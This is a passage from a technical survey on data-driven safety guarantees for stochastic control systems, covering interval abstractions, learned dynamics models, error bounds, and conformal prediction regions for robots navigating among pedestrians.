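The mountain car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to build up speed by rocking back and forth. Its controller succeeded in all 1,000 simulated runs at every sample size, even when the guarantee was only 0.055. The single upper bound for landing elsewhere can explain most of the gap between the guarantee and the simulated success rate. With 1,000 samples and about 32 million intervals, this bound is at least 2.5%, even if no sample landed outside the selected cells. The adversary can use this bound at every step, so a trip of 110 steps would have a guarantee of at most about 0.06. Ten times as many samples would raise this limit to 0.76, and a hundred times as many would raise it to 0.97. The reported guarantees are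 very close to these limits, so the low guarantee seems to reflect a lack of data rather than a bad controller.

Nazeri and colleagues prove that, because of the same effect, the guaranteed probability of staying safe forever is zero for every controller and every amount of data. They call such bounds artefacts of the abstraction. The abstraction seems less to blame than this suggests, because no finite data set can exclude a rare disturbance, such as a front door left open once in a billion steps, that would make the true probability zero as well. A designer who knows a limit on the disturbance can use it to rule out some transitions. Otherwise, the designer has to settle for a finite horizon or for a requirement that a run can complete, such as reaching a goal.

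In the one-room reach-avoid task, the ordinary IMDP gives a lower bound of zero on the probability of success, even with 100,000 samples. The room can move from each cell to about 370 others, which are so narrow that the inflated samples rarely fit inside any of them. A bound of zero also leads to a worse controller, because the search has nothing to maximize. With 1,000 samples, the IMDP's controller failed in every simulated run, while the two-layer controller succeeded in 99.6% of runs, although its guarantee also rounds to zero. On most other benchmarks, the second layer changes little and takes longer. For the mountain car, it increases the time to compute the controller from about 4 minutes to 19.

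For a finished controller and one starting state, plain simulation gives a stronger guarantee with far fewer samples. The 1,000 successful runs of the mountain car prove, with 99.9% confidence, a success probability of at least 0.993 from the starting state they used. DARSY needed about 75 billion samples to prove at least 0.974 at the same confidence. It therefore makes sense to simulate the controller again after the synthesis, with fresh random numbers. The abstraction is useful because it finds the controller and gives bounds for all 250,500 starting cells at once.

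### Counting along one axis at a time

Nazeri and colleagues build a factored IMDP from samples, estimating separate intervals for each coordinate of the next state. The table compares the factored IMDP with an ordinary one, using 5,000 samples for each cell-input pair and a confidence level of 95%.

| System | Dimensions | Memory, ordinary | Memory, factored | Bound, ordinary | Bound, factored |
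|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 162 MB | 35 MB | 0.777 | 0.813 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 369 MB | 140 MB | 0.594 | 0.626 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 6.2 GB | 0.4 GB | 0.563 | 0.760 |
| Planar robot | 4 | 80.2 GB | 3.4 GB | – | 0.788 |

The ordinary IMDP for the planar robot did not fit in the computer's 18 GB of memory. The factored version was also faster to build for the unicycle, taking 192 seconds instead of 371.

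With fewer intervals, each gets a larger share of δ. This can explain only part of the tighter bounds that Nazeri and colleagues attribute to it. By their formula, it saves about 23% of the samples for the unicycle, while the ordinary IMDP would need far more than 23% extra data to reach 0.760. The higher counts along each axis help more. Suppose the noise spreads the next state evenly over ten cells on each of three axes. Of 1,000 samples, one lands in each combined cell on average, but 100 land in each cell of a single axis. If each bound may fail with probability one in a billion, one sample in a combined cell gives an upper bound of 0.024, although the cell's true probability is 0.001. With 100 samples in a cell of a single axis, the bound is about 0.17, and multiplying the bounds for the three axes gives 0.005 for the combined cell.

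The multiplication requires the noise on different axes to be independent. Nazeri and colleagues prove, at least for the cell probabilities, that if this condition fails, no intervals for the separate axes can represent the true distribution, however wide they are. Many physical systems do not have independent noise. For example, a gust changes a drone's velocity and position together. A change of coordinates sometimes restores independence, but a designer has to justify this from knowledge of the system.

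### Whether the data meet the assumptions

A confidence of 99.9% accounts only for the chance of drawing unrepresentative samples. It assumes that the samples are independent, that the Lipschitz constant is valid and that there is enough data for every cell and input. If one of these assumptions fails, the true confidence can be far lower, and the computed result will not show it.

Measurements from a running system are often not independent. If the weather affects a room in the same way for 100 steps at a time, 10,000 readings contain only 100 independent observations. If none shows a failure, treating all 10,000 readings as independent gives an upper bound of 0.07% on the risk with 99.9% confidence, but the correct bound at that confidence is 6.7%.

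A Lipschitz constant is hard to check from data alone. DARSY's experiments draw all the samples from the middle of each cell. Suppose a faulty relay turns the heater to full power whenever the room is between 0.40 and 0.45 degrees too warm. With cells half a degree wide, no sample starts in this range, so no number of samples would reveal the fault. The relay makes the dynamics jump, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists. Badings and colleagues suggest taking the constant from expert knowledge or a worst-case analysis, or estimating it under additional smoothness assumptions. In their pendulum benchmark, the constant for the effect of the angle on the next angular velocity is 1.5, which equals the steepest slope of the gravity term in the pendulum equation, even though the tool treats that equation as unknown.

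The data must also cover dangerous states. Under the rule that cancels the deviation up to half a degree, the room is more than 0.75 degrees too warm in only about 9 of 100,000 steps. At one step per minute, collecting 1,000 samples from these states would take more than 20 years, and the samples would show the effects of only the inputs that this rule uses. Learning what other inputs do there would require trying them near the edge of the safe set.

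DARSY avoids this problem by resetting the simulator to any state it needs. The four-room benchmark has 20,736 cells and 16 inputs, which gives 331,776 combinations. At 100,000 samples per combination, the method needs about 33 billion samples. A real building that delivered one sample per second would take more than a thousand years to produce them. Badings and colleagues note that the method also accepts a fixed set of experimental data, but at these sample sizes its guarantees apply to the simulator. For example, if the simulator leaves out a window that may be open, the bound of 0.995 applies to a building whose window is always closed.

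## Guarantees that rest on a learned model of the dynamics

The interval methods in the previous section estimate the transitions separately for every cell and input, which can take billions of samples. A designer with less data can fit one model to all of it and synthesize a controller for that model. Each measurement then improves the predictions for nearby states as well. A proof about the model applies to the real system only if the designer knows how wrong the model can be.

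### From model error to a safety bound

Suppose that for every safe state x and permitted input u, the true distribution of the next state lies within a known distance of the predicted one. All distributions within that distance of the prediction form an ambiguity set. Robust dynamic programming over these sets gives a lower bound on the true system's safety probability, as with an IMDP, because the true distribution is one of those the adversary can choose.

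The distance bound must hold everywhere in the safe set, including where data are sparse. This is especially important in synthesis, because a search for the highest safety probability favours inputs for which the model overestimates safety. If the model overestimates the heater's output only at full power, the search will tend to produce a controller that relies on full power.

One possible distance is the total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. If it is at most ε, the true system can be treated as following the model at each step except with probability ε, when anything may happen. The guaranteed probability therefore falls by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^N over N steps, which is about 0.095 for ε = 0.001 and N = 100.

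This is wasteful because, like the error term in the older abstractions, it treats all misplaced probability as failure. If the learned model of the room misjudges the expected next temperature by 0.01 degrees, the total variation is 0.02, and the guarantee over 100 steps may drop by 0.87. Bounding the shift itself, and letting an adversary move the expected temperature by up to 0.01 degrees at each step, works much better. Under the rule that cancels the deviation, the 100-step risk from the setpoint then rises by less than a tenth from its original 6.7 in 100,000. Nazeri and colleagues likewise observe that closeness bounds that accumulate error over time can become conservative over long horizons, and they prefer to put the uncertainty directly into the transition model.

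### Gaussian process regression

Gaussian process regression fits a function to data and also computes how uncertain the fit is at each point. The designer first chooses a kernel κ(x, x'), which describes how closely the function's values at two states are related. A common choice is exp(−|x − x'|²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly this relation fades with distance. From measured outputs y at d states, the method computes a prediction μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

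μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = κ(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(x)

K contains the kernel values between the measured states, k(x) contains those between x and the measured states, I is the identity matrix, and s² accounts for measurement noise.

Suppose the room's heat loss depends on its temperature in an unknown way, and one measurement at the setpoint gives 0.3 degrees per step. With ℓ = 1 and s² = 0.01, the predicted loss at the setpoint is 0.30 with σ = 0.10. One degree away, the prediction is 0.18 with σ = 0.80, because the measurement provides little information there.

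The usual interpretation of σ assumes that the true function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, use a theorem that treats the function f as fixed but unknown. With probability at least 1 − δ over the measurement noise,

|μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ β · σ(x) for all x in the region at once.

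Up to a scaling factor, β is B + R√(2(Γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))). R measures the size of the noise. Γ is an upper bound on how much information the data can contain about the function, and it can itself be bounded using the kernel and the number of data points. B is an upper bound on the norm of the true function, where the norm measures the function's complexity relative to the kernel.

A certificate can easily account for such an error bound by requiring the growth condition to hold for every next state that the error allows. If the learned model of the room under the halving rule can be wrong by up to 0.05 degrees per step, then for B = x⁴ the allowed growth c rises from 0.00576 to about 0.0093, and the bound on the ten-step risk rises from 0.058 to 0.093.

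To build a finite abstraction, Jackson and colleagues compute the image of each cell under the fitted function and compare it with every target cell. In a one-dimensional example, suppose the image lies inside a target cell, 0.1 from its edge, and the error stays below 0.1 with probability 0.99. The lower bound on the transition probability is then 0.99. If the image lies 0.1 outside the target cell, the upper bound is 0.01. If it straddles the edge, the bounds are 0 and 1, which give no information.

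In the systems that Jackson and colleagues study, only the measurements are noisy. The true system always moves to the same next state from a given state and input, so these numbers, such as the 0.99, express confidence in the regression rather than the effect of random disturbances. If the regression is wrong at some state, it is wrong every time the system returns there. For a system that also has random disturbances, it is clearer to fix δ once, enlarge every image by β · σ, and compute the transition probabilities from the disturbances alone. As with the guarantees from sampled data, the result is a probability over the disturbances that holds with a confidence set by δ.

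In one experiment, Jackson and colleagues check which starting states of a two-dimensional linear system have at least a 0.95 probability of reaching a goal region without first entering a forbidden one. With only 100 data points, they can show that some cells of the state space meet this requirement and that others do not. The undecided region shrinks with 500 points and again with 2,000, though more slowly as the data grow.

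The computation is slow even in two dimensions. It took 91.2 hours for a nonlinear system with 2,000 data points and 16,384 cells, mostly to bound the images and errors of the cells. More data can loosen these bounds unless the program also searches more finely within each cell. The results hold for every choice of actions, but the abstraction can't be used to synthesize a controller because it assumes that the controller has the exact state, whereas the real controller gets only noisy measurements.

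### The bound that the data cannot supply

The norm B is the weak point of this approach. For the kernel above, a single bump of height 1 with the kernel's shape has norm 1. Functions that oscillate over distances shorter than the kernel's length scale have much larger norms, and a function with a jump, such as the heat supplied through the faulty relay in the last section, has no finite norm.

Data can show that an assumed B is too small, because any function that passes through the measured points has at least a certain norm, but no finite data set can show that B is large enough, because the true function may differ unexpectedly from the prediction between those points. Suppose the designer has noise-free measurements of the room at 0.4 and 0.5 degrees above the setpoint, and ℓ is 1. Midway between them, σ is 0.0018, so a guess of B = 10 gives a stated error limit of 0.018 degrees. If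 a fault makes the true value there differ from the prediction by 0.2 degrees, the true norm must be at least 113. The stated limit is then too small by a factor of 11, even though the model fits both measurements exactly.

Jackson and colleagues note that others often choose B by heuristics without guarantees. They propose calculating it by dividing the largest absolute value of the function by the square root of the smallest kernel value in the region. This formula can't be right in general, because a ripple with a very small amplitude can oscillate fast enough for its norm to exceed any given number, while the formula would still give a small B. Anyone who uses the formula is therefore still assuming that the true function has no such ripples.

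The length scale raises a similar problem. In the example, doubling ℓ reduces σ midway between the measurements to about a quarter of its value, so an overly long length scale makes the model's predictions look far more certain than they should. Nazeri and colleagues describe deriving valid error bounds when the kernel parameters are unknown as a significant challenge in itself. Physical knowledge can help, for instance if an engineer can rule out sudden changes in a room's heat loss, but a good fit to the data can't replace that knowledge.

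### Neural networks as models

A neural network can also learn the dynamics, and it scales better to large data sets than Gaussian process regression, whose basic computation grows with the cube of the number of data points. Building an abstraction or checking a certificate requires knowing where the network can send a whole cell of states. Network verification bounds this region by enclosing each nonlinear unit between straight lines.

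A common neural network unit outputs max(0, z). If its input z lies between −1 and 3 for all states in a cell, the output lies between z and 0.75(z + 1). Combining such lines through all the layers gives two linear functions that bound the network's output on that cell. Smaller cells usually make the bounds tighter. Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti developed a way to synthesize controllers for stochastic neural network models, and their linear bounds also work for other nonlinear dynamics. Mathiesen uses neural network models of a pendulum as a benchmark for barrier certificates.

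The resulting bound can be quite tight, but it applies to the network, not the real system. Even if the training data contain no temperatures more than half a degree from the setpoint, the network still predicts what happens 0.9 degrees away, and the proof treats this prediction as exact.

Testing on new data only partly closes this gap. Suppose 1,000 independent test predictions are all within 0.05 degrees of the truth. With 99.9% confidence, at most 0.69% of further predictions under the same conditions will have a larger error. Over 100 steps, however, the union bound only limits the chance of at least one larger error to 69%. The new controller may also take the room to temperatures that were rare in the test data, where the 0.69% bound no longer applies.

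Combining the test errors with Lipschitz constants bounds the error everywhere. If the system and the network have constants L₁ and L₂, the error at a distance r from a noise-free test point is at most the error measured at that point plus (L₁ + L₂)r. For the room, if both constants are 1 and the test points are 0.01 degrees apart, this adds at most 0.01 degrees. Such a grid is impractical in high dimensions, and L₁ must again come from outside knowledge.

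### Known dynamics with unknown noise

Sometimes the designer knows the equations but not the distribution of the disturbance. In the room, the designer can compute each disturbance from measured temperatures as w(k) = x(k+1) − x(k) − u(k). In *Data-Driven Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Disturbances*, Gracia, Boskos and colleagues (2024) estimate the distribution from N such samples. They then build an ambiguity set containing every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the estimate. This distance limits how far probability may move on average.

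The radius of the set must be large enough to include the true distribution with confidence 1 − β, where β is now the allowed chance of error. For the version of the distance used in their experiments, it is

expected distance + φ√d · √(2 ln(1/β)/N),

where d is the dimension of the noise, φ is the width of its range, and the first term is a known upper bound that shrinks as N grows. The noise must be bounded, and the designer must know its range.

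A Lipschitz constant then converts the distance between noise distributions into a distance between next-state distributions. In the finite model, the adversary can shift probability between cells as long as the average shift stays within this distance. Moving probability to a neighbouring cell adds nothing to the average shift, because the distance between two cells is measured between their closest points.

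An advantage of this approach over separate intervals for every transition is that it needs only one statement about the noise, so the allowed error does not have to be divided among the transitions.

Its disadvantage is that a small average distance still allows rare, large displacements. Suppose we know that the room's disturbances lie between −1.5 and 1.5 degrees, and we have a million samples. At confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the second term of the radius alone is 0.019 degrees. No temperature in the safe set is more than one degree from its edge, so the adversary can move at least 1.9% of the probability outside at every step. Over 100 steps, the guaranteed safety probability is at most 0.14, although the true probability starting from the setpoint is above 0.999. If none of the million samples exceeds one degree, direct counting at the same confidence limits the one-step risk from the setpoint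 to about 0.002%.

*Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances* (Gracia, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024) compares the Wasserstein method with direct counting for single cells and groups of cells. Its method does not require bounded noise. It uses the samples to learn a region that contains nearly all disturbances and treats any disturbance outside it as a possible failure. The table gives the average gap between the lower and upper bounds on the success probability, at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹.

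| System | Samples, Wasserstein | Gap | Samples, counting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum in wind | 10,000 | 0.744 | 10,000 | 0.007 |
| Robot with wet-floor task | 10,000 | 0.494 | 10,000 | 0.038 |
| Three-dimensional vehicle | 500 million | 0.447 | 1 million | 0.156 |
| Linear system, noise scales with state | 466,000 | 0.323 | 472,200 | 0.243 |

Counting therefore gave tighter bounds on all four systems, with 500 times fewer samples for the vehicle. The finite models differ somewhat in size, but for the pendulum, counting used only a quarter as many cells as the Wasserstein method. The Wasserstein bounds improve with more data, and with a million samples the pendulum's gap falls to zero to the precision reported. Gracia, Boskos and colleagues also have to merge similar samples to keep the computation manageable. For the vehicle, they merge 500 million samples into 8,869 groups,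 which increases the radius from 0.0022 to 0.0048.

### Learning averages instead of a model

A conditional mean embedding estimates the average value of a function h at the next state directly from data, without modeling the equations or the noise distribution. This average is all one needs to apply the recursion or check a certificate. The estimate is a weighted sum of h(x') over the next states x' in the data, with more weight on transitions that began near the current state and used a similar input. The weights are the same as in Gaussian process regression, but they multiply h(x') instead of x'.

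The matching distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their averages of any function with norm at most 1. If the true distribution lies within distance r of the estimate, the estimated average of h is off by at most r times the norm of h. For a certificate with norm 5 and r = 0.001, this adds 0.005 to the allowed growth per step and 0.05 to the risk bound over ten steps. The certificate should therefore be smooth, although a steep one often describes the risk better. The safety probability jumps at the edge of the safe set, so it has no finite norm for common smooth kernels, and a smooth bound must replace it.

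Calculating r requires a limit on how irregularly these averages change with the state and input. This limit is again a norm bound that data can refute but can't confirm.

### Choosing an assumption

The approaches differ most in what the designer must already know.

| Approach | Needed besides the data | What the data can test | Why the bound is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Kernel and norm bound | Whether the norm bound is too small | Uncertainty between data points |
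| Neural network | Limit on the model's error | Errors in conditions like those of the test | Enclosure of the network, plus the error margin |
| Wasserstein set | Equations and range of the noise | Whether a sample falls outside the range | Rare, large displacements |
| Conditional mean embedding | Kernel and norm bounds | Whether the norm bounds are too small | Large norms of steep functions |

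All four also need the disturbances or measurement errors in the data to be independent, which one can partly check by testing for obvious correlations. When the equations are reliable, it seems best to use them and count noise samples directly, since the range of a disturbance is easier to judge than the norm of an unknown function. A Gaussian process is more suitable when the equations are missing, the system has few dimensions and its behaviour is known to be smooth. For larger systems, a neural network may be the only practical model, but its error bound tends to have the least support.

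A designer who can't justify a particular error limit can instead ask how much error the guarantee tolerates. *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty* (2022) includes an example in which the noise is assumed to be Gaussian and the radius of the Wasserstein set determines how far the true distribution may be from the assumed one. The bounds become looser as the radius grows. In the room, even if the expected temperature is wrong by up to 0.1 degrees at every step, always in the worst direction, the 100-step risk from the setpoint stays below 0.1%. A heating engineer may well be able to say whether a model of the room is that accurate.

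## Prediction regions for other moving agents

An engineer can bound the error of a room's heating model, but nobody can do the same for a model of a pedestrian walking towards a delivery robot, because the pedestrian's path depends on intentions that the robot can't observe and that no reliable equation of motion describes. Designers can train neural networks on recordings of many people walking to forecast the next few seconds of a path from the last few. The trained network is usually a black box that predicts positions without indicating how far off they may be.

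In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) use such a predictor unchanged and measure its errors. They apply conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any predictor's past errors into a region that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability.

### From past errors to a region

Let α be the allowed miss rate, for example 5%. The designer trains the predictor on some of the recordings and sets K others aside for calibration. The rest takes four steps:

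1. Run the predictor on each calibration recording and measure the distance between the forecast position and the actual one.
2. Sort the K errors from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate the rank p = (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and let C be the p-th smallest error.
4. In operation, draw a circle of radius C around the new forecast.

With 100 calibration runs and a 5% miss rate, (K + 1)(1 − α) is 95.95, so C is the 96th smallest error.

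The proof uses only the new error's rank among all 101 errors. If every ordering of these errors is equally likely, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101 (ignoring ties). It lies within the circle if its rank is 96 or lower, so the probability of coverage is 96/101, or 95.05%. This argument does not depend on how the predictor works, so a poor predictor has a larger circle but the same coverage.

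The condition on the order, called exchangeability, is that the errors have the same joint distribution in any order. Independent recordings from the same distribution satisfy it. Successive errors within one recording generally don't, just like room readings taken in the same weather, so 100 recordings of 20 steps each count as 100 calibration runs, not 2,000. Exchangeability also fails if conditions change. If the heater in the room example relied on a weather forecast, one could learn little about the forecast errors in January from a hundred errors recorded in July.

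### Planning around the region

Lindemann and colleagues use these regions in a predictive controller that applies only the first input of each plan before replanning. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a pedestrian and C is 0.4 m. The planner keeps each planned position at least 0.9 m from the pedestrian's forecast position. As long as the pedestrian is within 0.4 m of the forecast, the true distance is at least 0.5 m. For other safety constraints, the planner multiplies C by the constraint's Lipschitz constant to get the margin.

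The circles have to contain the agent at every step of the trip. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies the union bound, which adds up the miss rates of the steps in a path. With a miss rate of 5% at each of 20 steps, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. To keep the total at 5%, Lindemann and colleagues split it equally, which leaves 0.25% per step. C is then the calibration error with rank (K + 1) × 0.9975, rounded up. This rank must not exceed K, which requires at least 399 calibration runs. With exactly 399, C is the largest error among them. With 100 runs the rank would be 101, so the circle would have to be infinitely large.

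Replanning makes the circles much smaller. A plan fixed at the start has to avoid 20 circles that grow with every step ahead and may leave no path between them. If the robot replans at every step, only the one-step forecast made at each step has to hold, and one-step forecasts are far more accurate. However, the guarantee requires the planner to find a permissible plan every time. When the circles block every path, the robot may stop, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. The guarantee also assumes that the robot's movements do not change how people walk.

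Lindemann and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulations of a mobile robot among pedestrians and a self-driving car at a crowded intersection. Their predictors were recurrent neural networks, which process a path one position at a time.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, avoid the split by giving each calibration run a single score:

R = max (error / σ), over all steps, forecast lengths and pedestrians,

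where σ is a typical error for that step, forecast length and pedestrian. The designer takes the 96th smallest of 100 scores and multiplies it by each σ to get the radii. All the circles then hold together with probability 95%. If typical errors are 0.1 m one step ahead and 1 m ten steps ahead, and the 96th smallest score is 2.5, the radii are 0.25 m and 2.5 m. Without the scaling, the distant forecasts would dominate the score and make the nearby circles far too large.

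With the single score, a finite region requires 19 calibration runs instead of 399. The region also tends to be smaller, because large errors often occur together in the same few runs, and the single score counts such a run once where the equal split allows for each error separately.

### What the 95% averages over

The 95% probability is over the random draw of both the calibration runs and the new situation, so it holds only on average over the two. The earlier guarantees from sampled data kept these two layers of probability separate.

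A given set of 100 calibration runs fixes the circle's size and its true coverage, though the designer doesn't know the coverage. If the runs are independent and the errors have no ties, the coverage varies across such sets according to a beta distribution with parameters 96 and 5. Its mean is 95.05%, but 44% of sets give a coverage below 95%. About one set in ten gives less than 92.2%, and one in a hundred gives less than 88.8%. More runs narrow this spread. With 1,000 runs, one set in a hundred gives less than about 93.3%.

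A designer can restore the separate confidence level by choosing a higher rank. The largest of 100 errors gives coverage of at least 95% with 99.4% confidence, by the same reasoning as for Clopper-Pearson intervals.

Even a perfectly calibrated circle has the right coverage only on average over situations. Suppose nine out of ten pedestrians walk straight on, and the circle covers 99% of them but only 59% of those who turn. The overall coverage is 95%. At a corner where everybody turns, coverage is 59%, yet the guarantee still holds because such corners are rare in the data. Conformal prediction guarantees the overall figure, called marginal coverage, rather than the figure for a given situation, called conditional coverage.

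Calibrating separately for corners and straight pavements helps if the robot can tell them apart in advance. Each group then needs at least 19 runs of its own for a 5% miss rate, so the groups will always be too broad to describe a particular pedestrian at a particular corner.

### When the crowd differs from the recordings

A robot may use prediction regions calibrated on data from an ordinary weekday and then meet the crowd leaving a concert. Such a difference between the calibration distribution and the one in operation is called a distribution shift, and it breaks exchangeability. Robust conformal prediction enlarges the region so that its coverage guarantee holds for every error distribution within some distance r of the calibration distribution. The size of the enlargement depends on the distance measure.

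If the shift increases each error by at most r metres, adding r to the radius is enough. If instead a share r of the probability may move to arbitrarily large errors, the designer must calibrate with a miss rate of α − r. For α = 5% and r = 3%, the miss rate is 2%, so C becomes the 99th smallest of 100 errors instead of the 96th. With the same α, no finite circle is large enough if r is 5% or more.

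A large r makes the circles large, so Rahaman and colleagues first try to reduce r. They assume that the robot can observe an indicator of the kind of crowd, such as traffic density or visibility. They train a generative model to produce artificial prediction errors for any value of this indicator. During operation, the robot measures the indicator, generates matching errors and calibrates on them. The robust margin then has to cover only the difference between the artificial and real errors.

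That difference is still unknown, and Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that r can't be determined without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a small amount of data from the new environment or, if there is no such data, from the most similar known environments. The guarantee therefore depends on an estimate that may be too small, much like the norm bounds for learned dynamics.

They tested the method in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. In ten variants they raised the agents' speeds slightly and shifted their goals sideways by increasing amounts. The target coverage was 90%. With circles calibrated only on the original environment, as in the method of Lindemann and colleagues, a robot that planned once at the start often collided. Replanning prevented many of these collisions even where the coverage had dropped. With the robust circles, coverage stayed on target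 and almost no collisions occurred in any of the ten variants, five of which the generative model had never seen. The shifts were mild, though, and the computation is slow. With up to 1,000 artificial errors it takes less than half a second per step, but the simulated robot's time step is an eighth of a second.

### Miss rates that hold only in the long run

Adaptive conformal prediction needs neither a limit on the shift nor a calibration set. It corrects the circle's size during operation. In the version that Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, use for robots, the controller keeps a working miss rate α(t) and computes the radius from the errors observed so far. After each step it updates

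α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − e(t)),

where e(t) is 1 if the forecast missed and 0 if the circle covered it, and γ is a learning rate. With α and γ both at 0.05, each covered step raises α(t) by 0.0025, which tends to shrink the circle. Each miss lowers it by 0.0475, which tends to enlarge the circle. If α(t) falls to zero or below, the circle becomes infinite, so the next forecast cannot miss.

A limit on the number of misses follows by adding up the updates. After T steps,

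α(T) − α(0) = γ(αT − number of misses).

Since a miss can happen only while α(t) is positive, α(T) never falls below −γ. The observed miss rate is therefore at most α + (α(0) + γ)/(γT). If α(0) is also 0.05, this bound is 7% after 100 steps and 5.2% after 1,000. The bound requires no assumption about how people move, so it holds under any distribution shift.

The guarantee on the long-run miss rate doesn't restrict when the misses happen. Suppose the people around a robot stand still for 95 steps and the predictor forecasts this exactly, so α(t) rises from 0.05 to 0.2875. Someone then walks across the robot's path for five steps, and the predictor is wrong at each one. α(t) stays at or above 0.0975 during these five steps, so the rule discards at least the largest tenth or so of past errors. More than nine tenths of past errors are zero, so the radius is zero at all five steps. After the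 fifth miss α(t) is back at 0.05, and the cycle can repeat forever. The long-run miss rate is then exactly 5%, but the circle fails at every step when someone moves.

A higher learning rate shortens such a run of misses but makes infinite circles more frequent. Dixit and colleagues aim to keep the robot safe with a given probability at each time, but their theorem covers only the average over time, and only for forecasts one step ahead. For longer forecasts, they assume that the next errors will be similar to recent ones.

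Liang and colleagues combine the fixed and adaptive approaches. Their robot starts with the fixed calibration and tests whether its new errors have the same distribution as the calibration errors. If the test detects a difference, the robot switches to adaptive circles. The robot has to collect a batch of new errors before it can run the test, and it relies on the fixed calibration until then. The test may also fail to detect a difference because it has too little data.

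### Collisions and delays in simulated crowds

Most of the recent results on dense crowds use adaptive regions. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a controller to cross a 12-metre square with 20 pedestrians. The controller receives the prediction circles as an extra input, and the training limits how far the robot may intrude into them. CrowdNav++ and SafeCrowdNav in the table are earlier learned controllers.

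| Controller | Trips with a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdNav++ | 13.8% | 15.0 s |
| SafeCrowdNav | 10.9% | 13.1 s |
| New controller without circles | 7.3% | 12.9 s |
| Circles as input only | 5.9% | 13.4 s |
| Circles as input, with limited intrusion | 2.9% | 17.5 s |

Showing the circles to the controller helps a little, but most of the improvement comes from limiting the intrusion, which also makes trips about 30% longer. The quality of the forecasts matters less. The collision rate is 3.7% with a predictor that assumes each person keeps walking at their current velocity.

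The collision rate rose to 12.8% when a fifth of the pedestrians could walk at up to 2 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed, and to 5.7% when people walked in groups. It fell to 1.0% when the pedestrians followed a different model of walking. Yao and colleagues measured these rates but do not prove a bound on the probability of a collision.

*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) replaces the circles with ellipses that stretch in the direction where the predictor tends to be wrong. It also adjusts the training penalty according to the worst 5% of trips instead of the average trip. The table compares this controller with Yao and colleagues' controller in a slightly different simulation.

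| Crowd | Collisions, circles | Collisions, ellipses | Time, circles | Time, ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 2.7% | 2.2% | 17.5 s | 17.0 s |
| Crossing the robot's route | 26.8% | 21.4% | 18.8 s | 17.4 s |
| Merging into the route | 19.9% | 13.3% | 31.7 s | 27.2 s |
| Speeding up during the trip | 30.1% | 24.3% | 17.8 s | 17.0 s |

In the familiar crowd, the difference is 28 collisions against 34 in 1,250 trips, which could easily be chance. In the unfamiliar crowds, the ellipses reduce collisions and save time, but the robot still collides on at least one trip in eight. Part of the gain comes from the new training, which Li and colleagues also tested with circles. Switching from circles to ellipses under that training lowered the collision rate by a further 4.2, 1.9 and 0.8 percentage points in the three unfamiliar crowds.

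In Li and colleagues' coverage measurements, misses cluster much as in the example of the people standing still. In the crossing crowd, with a target of 90%, the circles covered 88% of one-step forecasts at step 10, 52% at step 40 and 91% at step 80. The ellipses did better at step 40, covering 74%. Each step lasts a quarter of a second, so step 40 is ten seconds into a trip of about 18 seconds, probably around the time the robot meets the crowd. Li and colleagues cap the size of the regions so that the robot can keep moving. This cap may explain part of the drop, and it means that even the long-run guarantee no longer applies.

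*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner without such a cap, based on the method of Dixit and colleagues, with eight pedestrians walking towards the robot. The planner had few collisions but took 102 seconds on average, compared with 39 for the paper's own planner. In some settings it never reached the goal within the time limit. Its prediction circles repeatedly became infinite, leaving it no permissible path.

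In CoCoNav, the planner may enter a prediction region at a penalty, so it always finds some path. A separate check then accepts the path only if it stays outside all the regions. If the path fails, the robot looks for a safe evasive manoeuvre and brakes if it finds none. In one comparison, adding the check lengthened the average trip from 26.8 to 28.8 seconds. The theorem again concerns a long-run average. It bounds the share of steps with too little clearance by the sum of the target miss rate, a term that shrinks over time, and the share of steps at which the robot overlooked a pedestrian or found no action that passed the check. This last share is unknown before the trip.

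With 4 to 12 pedestrians, CoCoNav reached the goal in at least 80% of trials and collided in at most 10%. Each setting had only ten trials, so even zero collisions would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to 26%. With eight pedestrians walking in random directions, one trial had a collision in the main experiment, and two did in a separate experiment with the same planner.

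## People who react to the machine

Conformal prediction measures how far people stray from a forecast, but it does not model why they move as they do. A robot can also predict people from what they are trying to achieve, such as reaching a door by a short route. The usual model of this kind assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they tend to choose good actions but not always the best one. The probability of an action u in state x is

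P(u | x) = exp(β · Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β · Q(x, u')),

where Q(x, u) is the value of the action to the person and the sum runs over all available actions u'. The coefficient β sets how strongly value determines the choice. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best one becomes almost certain.

Suppose a person can walk straight to a door or take a detour that is one metre longer, and Q is the negative of the distance walked. With β = 10, the person takes the direct route with probability 0.99995. With β = 0.05, the probability is 0.51, so knowing the goal hardly helps predict the route.

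### Inferring how well the model fits

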